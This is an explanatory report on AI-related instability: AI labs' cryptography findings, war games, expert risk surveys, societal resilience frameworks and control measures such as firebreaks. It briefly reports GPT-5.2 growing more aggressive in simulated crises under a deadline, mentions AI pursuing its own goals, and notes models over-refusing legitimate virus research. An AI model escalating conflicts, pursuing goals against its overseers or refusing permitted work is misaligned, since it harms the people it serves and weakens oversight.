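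Specialists reacted very quickly, without waiting months for referees, because a computer had already checked the proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published a refutation that its own AI had found. Others applied the result to *structured lattices*, the mathematical objects behind several new encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of academic and industry experts, mentions attacks on these lattices in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attacks use the refutation, and the computation they need grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. CIRG still recommended moving to the new standards.

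Google DeepMind's announcement in November concerned RSA, a much older method that protects websites and lets computers verify digital signatures. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out those primes can break it. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and to factor keys when the product is 1,024 bits long. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* (Antipov, 2026) puts the saving in computing costs at a factor of 3.5. A single forgery still took four billion requests.

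Old devices and neglected systems that still use 1,024-bit keys became somewhat less safe. Most of the internet did not depend on these keys, because websites had moved to keys of at least 2,048 bits years before the discovery. American standards stopped allowing 1,024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013. By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work to break as a 1,024-bit one. Closing that gap would take about 17 successive improvements as large as DeepMind's.

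AI has also been making steady progress against smaller keys. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number, 16 days after the previous record, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Larger keys protect well against steady progress like this but much less against an entirely new method, because the billion-fold gap is based on attackers using the old one.

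### The findings that remain secret

In late November rumours spread that an AI laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency added to the alarm by announcing that it was examining the claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a method by which a future quantum computer could attack structured lattices. It had given CIRG's members two weeks to study the results in private. They concluded that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the present standards, vastly more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible.

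Knodel (2026) sensibly concludes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption is not the same as breaking a working system. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that on 3 December experts still said they had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

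On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are withholding their methods and did not name the systems affected.

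Outsiders have had to guess where the weakness is, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that it is in P-256, an *elliptic curve* method that much of the internet uses. However, cryptographers can use "broken" to mean something much milder than other people would. Filippo Valsorda, another expert, came to suspect something similar from the list of methods in the NSA's guidance, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not say any of them has been weakened.

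Fortunately, a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years developing *post-quantum* encryption, which uses different mathematics, to resist future quantum computers. Their work turned out to help against a second danger that few people had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their secret findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and NIST (2026), which publishes the standards, remains confident in them.

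Installing the replacement takes much longer than inventing it. An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 to finish everything. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Rich software companies can do that more easily than a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment. Soghoian worries that panic will lead others to rush the change without enough testing and take down important systems. The danger resembles the one in the last row of the bank's table, except that nearly every organisation would be making the same difficult change in the same few years.

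Secrecy makes the rush harder to manage. If the weak method were known, hospitals could replace it first, but attackers could also concentrate on it. Withholding the details for a few months seems justified if organisations use the time, but harder to justify if they do not know where to start. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the laboratories' research into AI and cryptography and wants to see any future findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from looking.

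### What would make a discovery more dangerous

None of the published discoveries let anyone with few resources attack a system that most people still use. A discovery would do more harm if it allowed attacks on a widely used method from ordinary computers and reached criminals or a hostile government before the method was replaced.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb shows how timing matters. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the years needed to install new encryption, and z the years until someone can break the old kind. Some secrets will leak if:

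x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep medical records private for 20 years and needs 5 years to change its systems. If an attack on its encryption becomes practical in 15 years, the hospital is already too late, because a thief can copy encrypted records today and read them then. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. People used to estimate how long it would take for an attack to become practical by following progress in quantum computers, which are large, expensive and take years to build. AI could shorten that time from many years to a few months with a single idea, and nobody outside the laboratory would know in advance.

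Forged signatures could do damage faster than stolen secrets. A computer checks the digital signature on a software update to confirm that it comes from the supplier. If criminals could forge the signatures of a company like CrowdStrike and get their files to its customers, they could deliberately cause an outage like the one in July 2024. The victims would then have good reason to distrust the next update, which might be the repair. To recover, they would need another way to tell real updates from false ones, such as keys already installed for a second, unrelated signature method.

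CIRG recommends such combinations for encryption, along with systems that let engineers replace one method quickly. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) treats this ability to switch as the real measure of readiness, since no single method is certain to last. If two methods each have a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both fail. The risk is probably higher when the same few AI models are searching for weaknesses in both, because the failures are then less likely to be independent.

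In some fields, a defence that fails has no ready replacement. If an AI system discovered a reliable way to track submarines, a nuclear state that relied on hiding its missiles at sea might need a decade or more to rebuild its deterrent, and its rivals would know this.

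## War games and surveys of experts

No government has yet had to decide how to respond to a rival whose AI is about to pull far ahead. In a *policy game*, people practise such decisions. Teams play governments or companies. Facilitators describe what has happened, and each team chooses its next move, often without knowing the others' plans. The facilitators then work out the consequences, sometimes with dice, and start the next round.

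A war game can show which choices tempt people and which ones they overlook, but not how likely an outcome is, because the designers choose the starting situation. Suppose players attack in a fifth of the games in which a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. At best, that result helps to estimate how likely a real state would be to attack in the same situation. The chance of a real attack also depends on how likely the situation is to occur. If a real state would also attack a fifth of the time, a 10% chance of facing the situation means a 2% chance of an attack, and a 50% chance of facing it means a 10% chance of an attack.

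### Intelligence Rising

Since 2019, a group of academics has been developing *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session. Four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They sit around a table with cards and dice for four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, prefers playing in person to playing online, where people tend to lose interest or answer emails.

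The designers based their conclusions on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. In the games, technology companies generally end up racing each other. They stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Teams try to accumulate researchers, data and computing power. When something disrupts the supply of chips, AI progress slows but does not stop, and the situation becomes less stable.

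Cooperation also recurs. American companies and the American government often argue about autonomous weapons but then make a deal over policy or resources. Countries reach agreements with each other, though these do not always hold.

A pattern that recurs across dozens of groups is unlikely to be the work of one reckless player. But all the groups played versions of the same game, and its designers built it to resemble a race and to teach people about catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that the players raced. The companies' habit of promising safety in public and neglecting it in private is more informative, because a race does not require it. The attacks are more informative than the racing but less informative than the neglect of safety, because the designers made military force available and falling behind frightening, but the players still chose to use force.

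The evidence also comes from facilitators' impressions, and "sometimes" could mean three games or twenty. Gruetzemacher told Axios he would like to run the game in Washington, especially for members of the Trump administration. People with real responsibility might be more careful than other players, for whom starting a war in a game has little consequence. They might also be less careful, if they know that their careers depend on not looking weak. When a game has a fixed end time, players can also gamble in the last round without having to deal with the results. GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in Payne's simulated crises when it had a deadline, and people may do the same.

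### Beliefs about timing

RAND's 2026 game *Breakwater* is about the rivalry between the United States and China, and how beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect the risks that players take. These beliefs matter because the theory of preventive war depends on what leaders expect. Nobody can observe how a real leader would act on the belief that AGI is two years away until a leader believes it.

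A government may find a risky act of sabotage much more attractive if it expects its rival to build AGI soon, even if its own aims and character are unchanged. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that something defuses the rivalry, such as a treaty or a change of leader. If the government expects its rival to build AGI in 15 years, there is a 79% chance that the rivalry will be defused before then. If it expects AGI in two years, the chance is only 19%.

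War game designers could test whether expecting AGI soon makes players take more risks by giving different groups the same crisis and changing only the date when the briefing says AGI will arrive. If groups who expected AGI soon took no more risks than the rest, that would be good evidence against the fear that talk of an imminent breakthrough is itself dangerous. If they did take more risks, the result would still depend on players believing the briefing, whereas real leaders hear conflicting advice about AGI and many may not believe any of it.

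### What finance experts worry about

Surveys can cover many more people than a war game, but their results depend heavily on the question. In autumn 2026 the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked its panel of finance experts two questions about the AI boom. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* summarises them as whether the amount of money riding on AI puts the broader economy at risk, and whether the way money flows within the industry makes that risk worse.

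On the first question, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed, pointing out that the hyperscalers dominate share indexes and are taking on more debt. Steve Kaplan of Chicago also agreed but thought the expected benefits made the risk well worth taking. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed. He compared the bet on AI to the bet on the internet in 1999 and said that the biggest dangers, such as war or a financial crisis, hit many industries at once. Neither Kaplan nor Cochrane sounds very alarmed.

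The experts disagreed more usefully on the second question. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought circular financing makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT replied, in effect, that somebody has to bear the risk, and that if chipmakers lend to their own customers, less of it ends up in banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. The deals reminded him of telecoms suppliers that lent to their customers in 1999, but Nvidia's loans are small compared with its cash flow.

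Parker's argument is a good reply to the IMF's worry about wrong-way risk, as long as the chipmakers can absorb the losses. According to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, the Federal Reserve said in its November stability report that large companies might absorb losses that would otherwise spread, but that their exposure may be far greater than their balance sheets suggest. Debts, guarantees and leases that have not yet started could exceed $3 trillion.

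The same report includes a survey in which 87% of respondents named AI as a prominent risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring (International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) gives the same figures). The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that its outreach seeks the events that would cause most concern "should they occur". The 87% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of a crisis, and respondents could name AI even if they thought one unlikely.

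In the Federal Reserve's survey, "AI" also covered several different dangers, including cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits. The sample was probably small. The published shares (87%, 52%, 48% and 43%) match 20, 12, 11 and 10 people out of 23, and the Federal Reserve consulted about two dozen people in earlier rounds. The rise since spring is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but it may reflect the opinions of about ten people.

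Other surveys of financiers have the same limitation. SIFMA's *Resilient Growth Meets Rising Uncertainty* (2026) polled economists at American financial firms in the middle of the year. The downside risk they named most often was a correction in AI investment, which 59% cited, according to Bursa's *The Biggest Risks to the US Economy in 2026*. But AI investment was also the upside risk they named most often, and they expected the economy to grow by 2.2%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* mentions a Bank of America survey in which almost 40% of fund managers chose the hyperscalers' spending as the most likely source of a panic in debt markets, but a manager could choose that answer while thinking a panic had only a 1% chance of happening.

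### MIT's catastrophic risks

For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. For each risk, they assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts included academics, government officials, staff of AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies.

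On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations carry on as they are. The five most severe risks were AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. AI systems that pursue their own goals were among the other 19. With cost-effective precautions, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks, including inequality and unemployment, and above 5% for all 24.

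These figures are less startling given how broadly the researchers defined a catastrophe. It could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and that sum is less than 0.1% of a year's world output. Grey and Segerie's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times as many deaths as MIT's. A 10% chance of an AI disaster as costly as Katrina is a good reason to act, but it is a very different claim from a 10% chance that civilisation comes close to collapse.

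The method could also have inflated the numbers. People who must divide 100% among several categories tend to put something in each one. Someone who had no idea and split the 100% evenly among five levels would give catastrophe 20%. An average can also be far from what most experts think. If 80 experts say 1% and 20 say 50%, the average is 10.8%.

The estimates are also hard to accept together. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. The experts' implied total is lower because many of the risks overlap. A cyberattack, for example, could also cause a financial loss and spread false information. But few people who give 10% for each risk seem likely to have checked what their answers imply together.

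### Separating disaster from extinction

The best-known probabilities about AI are for human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and they are often quoted as if they covered everything that could go wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is useful because it asked about extinction and lesser catastrophes separately. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which is close to Grey and Segerie's threshold. The participants were experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median estimates for AI were:

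| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

Both groups therefore thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The catastrophe question covers engineered pandemics and rogue AI as well as wars and collapsing economies, so even the 2.1% estimate includes risks other than instability.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%. Concern about harms short of this was more widespread. For example, 71% thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

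Forecasts about the economy are less dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 experienced forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The experts' median forecast was economic growth of 2.5% a year, close to the historical trend, even though they expected significant progress in AI.

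This is compatible with the economists' warning in July, because a median does not show unlikely extremes. An economist who sees an 85% chance of growth near 2.5% and a 15% chance of a deep slump will give a median of about 2.5%. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey mentioned extreme outcomes, including existential risks, especially if AI progresses rapidly.

### Why professions disagree

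Economists and AI researchers start from different evidence. Several economists in the institute's survey doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has and because power stations, data centres and factories take years to build. An AI researcher who has watched models beat one test after another has less reason to treat the past as a limit. The two groups may also differ because economists know how slowly firms reorganise, while AI researchers know how quickly models improve.

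The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* describes a separate poll of economists on whether AI would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in America and western Europe within ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European results were almost the same. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, an effect is substantial if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. Two economists could therefore expect the same growth and still give different answers.

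Experts' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other researchers about every *occupation*, and the corresponding date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks.

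Surveys of AI safety researchers or bank traders also partly reflect who chose those jobs. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to become an AI safety researcher, and someone who runs a bank's trading desk spends the day thinking about credit.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports a debate among 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved much after long debate. They were closer on the chance that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, including a major fall in population or wellbeing, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about speed, and most of the argument about instability also depends on speed.

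### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that by 2025 an AI system would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI systems did it in July 2025. Any estimate of instability that relies on slow progress, including the superforecasters' 2.1%, should probably be higher.

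But people who correctly predict what AI will be able to do can still be wrong about the effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI became very good at reading scans, but hospitals still needed more radiologists. The institute later checked the answers to the tournament's short-term questions and found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

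Economists' calm forecasts offer little reassurance about a crash either. *There will be growth in the spring* (Ahir and Loungani, 2014) examined 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009. The consensus of professional forecasters had not predicted any of them by the end of the previous year. Forecasters are good at predicting ordinary years, and a median forecast of 2.5% growth mainly describes an ordinary year.

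Forecasts of rare events take a long time to test. If one person gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2030, another gives it 1%, and it does not happen, that outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. MIT's list can be tested sooner because it covers 18 risks. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of reaching 2030 without one would be only 15%. At 1% each, it would be 83%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the experts' estimates, but the more the risks overlap, the weaker that evidence would be. If there is a crash or a war, people will have to agree on whether AI caused it before they can use it to judge the estimates.

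## How much shock a society can absorb, and how that can be raised

A country can prepare for a shock without knowing how likely it is, but it needs some idea of how much it could already withstand. Researchers can't test a country to its breaking point, so they measure things they expect to matter in a crisis, such as hospital beds or trained staff, and infer the country's resilience from those.

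### Scoring a country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts to AI an approach used in fields such as disaster planning. An assessor picks a risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and examines three aspects of a society. *Vulnerability* means the background conditions that make the society easier to harm. *Coping capacity* means the resources it can use immediately when a shock arrives. *Adaptive capacity* is its ability to change its institutions and practices so that later shocks do less harm.

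Nobody can directly measure qualities such as a society's dependence on digital services or its capacity to cope, so the assessor chooses indicators for them. The share of people online might represent dependence, for example, and the rate at which organisations install software patches might represent coping capacity.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Some of their results were:

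| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 97.1% of people are online; 30.5% of firms with at least ten employees reported attacks, against a rich-country average of 19.5% | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | A national response centre that works around the clock; 1.8 million software developers on the website GitHub | Full marks for real-time disease surveillance, but medical stockpiles that some specialists consider too small |
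| Adaptive capacity | A place in the top tier of a UN agency's cybersecurity index, but only 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 | No requirement for sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders |

The result depends heavily on which indicators the assessor chooses. The UN index can place Australia in the top tier for cybersecurity while 85% of the country's government bodies fall short, because the index mainly scores commitments, such as laws and national agencies. The hospital comparison may be unfair, since the Australian figure seems to leave out private hospitals. Most of the 1.8 million developers are presumably not security specialists. The entry on Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents appears to be a grade of B-minus from Claude.

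Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the indicators into a score. They had no definition of an ideal society and no second country for comparison, so they could not judge whether Australia was resilient enough, though they could suggest improvements such as bigger stockpiles and DNA screening. Their assessment also describes a single moment, so a country that is rapidly training security staff could look the same as one that is losing them.

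In 2024 the IMF released an AI Preparedness Index that rates 174 economies from 0 to 1 on four equally weighted areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Rich countries averaged 0.68, emerging economies 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32.

The IMF's index mostly measures how ready a country is to adopt AI and benefit from it, not how well it could survive a shock. Widespread internet access raises a country's score, but Gandhi and colleagues count it as a vulnerability. Both choices are reasonable, because internet access lets the government send a village emergency money by phone but also exposes the village's payment system to hackers.

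### Thresholds, neighbours and surprises

An average score can hide a weakness in one area. On an index like the IMF's, a country that scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.3 in the fourth gets 0.75, the same as a country that scores 0.75 in all four. If the response to a crisis depends on the area where the first country is weak, its strengths elsewhere may not help.

Neither method shows where a system would break. A hospital with 100 intensive care beds, 80 of them full, can take 20 more patients without much trouble, but it has no bed for the 21st. An index might give each extra bed the same weight, even though the harm from a surge rises suddenly once the beds run out.

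Scoring countries separately also misses the resources they share. Suppose ten countries each have a contract with the same factory for emergency power equipment, and the factory can supply only two of them at a time. All ten would get full marks for having a contract, but a shock that hit them all at once would leave eight without equipment. Systems within a country also depend on each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, gives an example from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

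A society's ability to absorb unexpected shocks is even harder to assess, because assessors choose indicators with particular dangers in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the difficulty of preparing for unknown incidents as a challenge for the whole field.

Covid tested one such index, the Global Health Security Index, from which Gandhi and colleagues took many of their Australian figures. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, but both then had more Covid deaths per person than many countries with much lower scores. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) later adjusted for age and uncounted deaths and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the top-ranked United States was a clear exception.

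### Stress tests

Financial regulators test banks by specifying a shock and calculating whether each bank would survive it. A regulator might assume that unemployment doubles and house prices fall by 30%. It then estimates how many borrowers would default, subtracts the losses from each bank's capital (roughly, its owners' money) and checks whether enough is left.

Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and capital of 10. In a stress test scenario, borrowers default on loans of 12 and the bank recovers half of that, so it loses 6. It also earns 1 from its other business. Its capital falls to 5, or 5.3% of its remaining loans of 94, so it passes the test if the minimum is 4.5%. If the bank recovers only 40% of the bad loans, its capital falls to 4.1% of its remaining loans and it fails the test. The regulator can then stop it from paying dividends or make it raise more capital.

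A small change in one assumption can reverse this result, so passing the test does not prove safety. But the test gives a threshold, and someone has to act on a failure.

Few governments run anything like a bank stress test for a whole society. A bank's losses can be measured in money, but no common unit covers hospital beds, police morale and trust in the courts. Water companies, supermarkets and ministries keep separate records, and some would rather not share them. No regulator can order all of them to fix the problems a test reveals. Publishing the results could also help an attacker.

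Governments hold exercises to test how well they would handle a crisis, but unlike a bank that fails a stress test, they can choose not to fix the weaknesses they find. In October 2016, British officials practised responding to a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that the country's plans could not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic, but they had not carried out many of the recommendations when Covid arrived.

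A *reverse stress test* is more useful for preparing for surprises. It starts with a failure, such as a benefits office that cannot pay anyone for a month, and works backwards to possible causes. The list of causes will be incomplete, but a second way of paying people will help whether the cause is a cyberattack, a bad update or something nobody thought of.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applies stress testing to people who work with AI. Researchers make the AI less reliable and measure how much of people's performance remains. They also check performance without AI, which should not change. A hospital could use such a test before letting nurses depend on an AI system to decide which patients are most urgent. It would still have to find out whether it could cope as a whole, since small delays by each nurse could add up to a long queue.

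### Named threats and general resilience

*Specific resilience* protects against one named threat, as a vaccine stockpile does. *General resilience* helps against many shocks, including ones nobody foresaw.

A measure designed for one threat usually reduces the losses from that threat more than general resilience does. Suppose a stockpile would cut the losses from one disease by 80%, while spending the same money on general resilience would cut losses from every danger by 20%. The stockpile is the better purchase only if that disease accounts for more than a quarter of all expected losses. The case for general resilience is therefore stronger when a government knows less about what is coming.

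But general resilience is expensive, and most of the expense recurs every year:

| Source of resilience | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | A hospital that usually fills 80 of its 100 beds can take 20 more patients, instead of 5 if it usually fills 95 | 15 more empty beds on an ordinary day |
| Manual fallbacks | Engineers can run a power grid by telephone and by hand | Staff must keep practising a slower method, so automation saves less |
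| Diverse suppliers | One faulty product cannot stop everything | Smaller discounts, and two systems to learn and repair |
| Fiscal room | A government can borrow to replace lost wages | To make room to borrow 20% of a year's output, it must save 2% of output a year for ten years, ignoring interest and growth |
| Public trust | People leave their money in the bank and follow emergency advice | Officials must admit mistakes and publish embarrassing findings |

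A manual fallback that costs £1 million a year and would save £30 million in an outage is worthwhile if outages happen more than once in 30 years. But most years would have no outage, so a finance director who cut the fallback could look efficient. General resilience also has limits. Empty hospital beds don't stop a bank run, though fiscal room and trust help in most emergencies.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) value resilience because it can prepare people for unforeseen events, but they worry that the word is becoming a buzzword. Technology companies have used it in advertising and to argue against regulation. Talk of resilience can also imply that AI is inevitable and that the people it harms are responsible for adjusting.

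Simons and colleagues propose assessing the companies that supply AI agents. A company adds to vulnerability when more of society depends on its product. It adds to coping capacity if it gives customers tools to notice and stop a failure, and to adaptive capacity if it limits risky uses or reports failures so that others can learn from them. Simons and colleagues applied these ideas to Microsoft's public documents, which are good evidence of what the company promises but much weaker evidence of whether its controls work.

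### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most efforts to make advanced AI safe act on the first two steps, for example by making a model refuse certain requests. *Adaptation* acts on the last three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the wider damage.

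For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements that make attackers easier to catch. Defence might mean using AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation, and drills for restarting the grid. Rerunning an election is also a remedy if voters have been badly misled, though Romania's experience suggests that doing so can greatly reduce trust.

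The effects of avoidance, defence and remedies multiply. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence stops half of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from each attack that succeeds, total damage falls to an eighth, even though no single measure works especially well. But if AI makes attacks eight times as common, total damage returns to its original level.

Bernardi and colleagues give two main reasons for not relying on developers' restrictions. First, dangerous capabilities get cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If prices kept falling at that rate, a capability that cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years, and many more people could build it without safeguards. Second, restrictions can block legitimate uses along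 with harmful ones, as when a model that refuses to discuss viruses hinders vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

The scheme works best when there is a particular dangerous use to stop. It helps less when harm comes from ordinary behaviour, such as a hundred funds selling at once. Each fund is using its software properly, so there is little misuse for avoidance measures to prevent, although a trading halt can still defend the market and central bank lending can repair some of the damage.

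Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly spotting a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Britain took decades to respond to the dangers of smoking after scientists understood them. That would be far too slow for a technology that improves every few months.

### Resilience as an advantage

Governments tend to think of AI as a race, in which spending on safety can look like slowing down. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper from July, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could help a country win. He applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI and expects damaging incidents to become routine. Success then depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after the damage from accidents is subtracted. A country that develops advanced AI second but handles accidents better could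 overtake the leader.

In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up's accident costs are only 5% lower than the leader's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the runner-up starts five years late. If accidents cost the leader 98 a year, it gains 2 a year while the runner-up gains 6.9, and the runner-up's total gains overtake the leader's about two years after it starts. But if accidents cost the leader only 50 a year, the annual gains are 50 and 52.5, and the runner-up takes a hundred years to catch up. The numbers are invented, and Jackson accepts that resilience is less decisive when accidents do less damage. His argument is a good reason to prepare in case AI goes badly, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that expects AI to go well.

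His practical suggestions do not depend on the race. He wants "firebreaks" that stop an incident from spreading, such as a cap on how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour. Infrastructure companies should keep ways to operate without AI, even if these are slow and cost money to maintain. Data centres should be able to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the others. Emergency services should settle in advance whether they have the authority to disconnect a data centre, because they may not have time to negotiate once an AI agent there is disrupting a city's infrastructure.

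Most of these measures work even if no one knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty program caused the trouble. That is a large advantage during a military standoff, when a government might otherwise have to guess the cause.

But a firm may not protect itself if its partners do not. Suppose a firm's own AI has a 10% chance of causing it a loss of 100, and preventing this costs 8. If its partners are safe, protection saves 10 on average and is worth buying. If there is a separate 30% chance that a partner's failure will cause the same loss anyway, protection saves only 7, less than it costs. Firms that would all protect themselves if the others did might therefore all go unprotected. Jackson suggests firms cooperate, with governments taking the lead where necessary. Liability and insurance rules could also make careless firms pay for more of the damage they cause.

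### Few measures have a track record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. It groups these efforts by whether they help society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to harm. Its examples for cyberattacks are extra login checks, networks that staff can divide to isolate an infection, offline backups, and incident reporting. Its examples for job losses include monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining and lifelong learning.

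Many of these measures come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI, and some should transfer better than others. An offline backup restores files whether a person or an AI system wrote the virus that destroyed them, but school lessons on spotting fake videos could become useless once the fakes are good enough.

Resilience is also short of money. The largest sum the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions is a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, but that also covers other causes. Its other examples are $50 million from OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic, up to £4 million from Britain's AI Security Institute and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. These smaller sums total less than $70 million, or about 0.2% of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the list is incomplete and governments already pay for things like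 hospitals and backup power. Still, underinvestment is to be expected, because whoever pays for resilience gets only a small part of the benefit.

### Slowing down instead

Slower progress in AI would also give institutions more time. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

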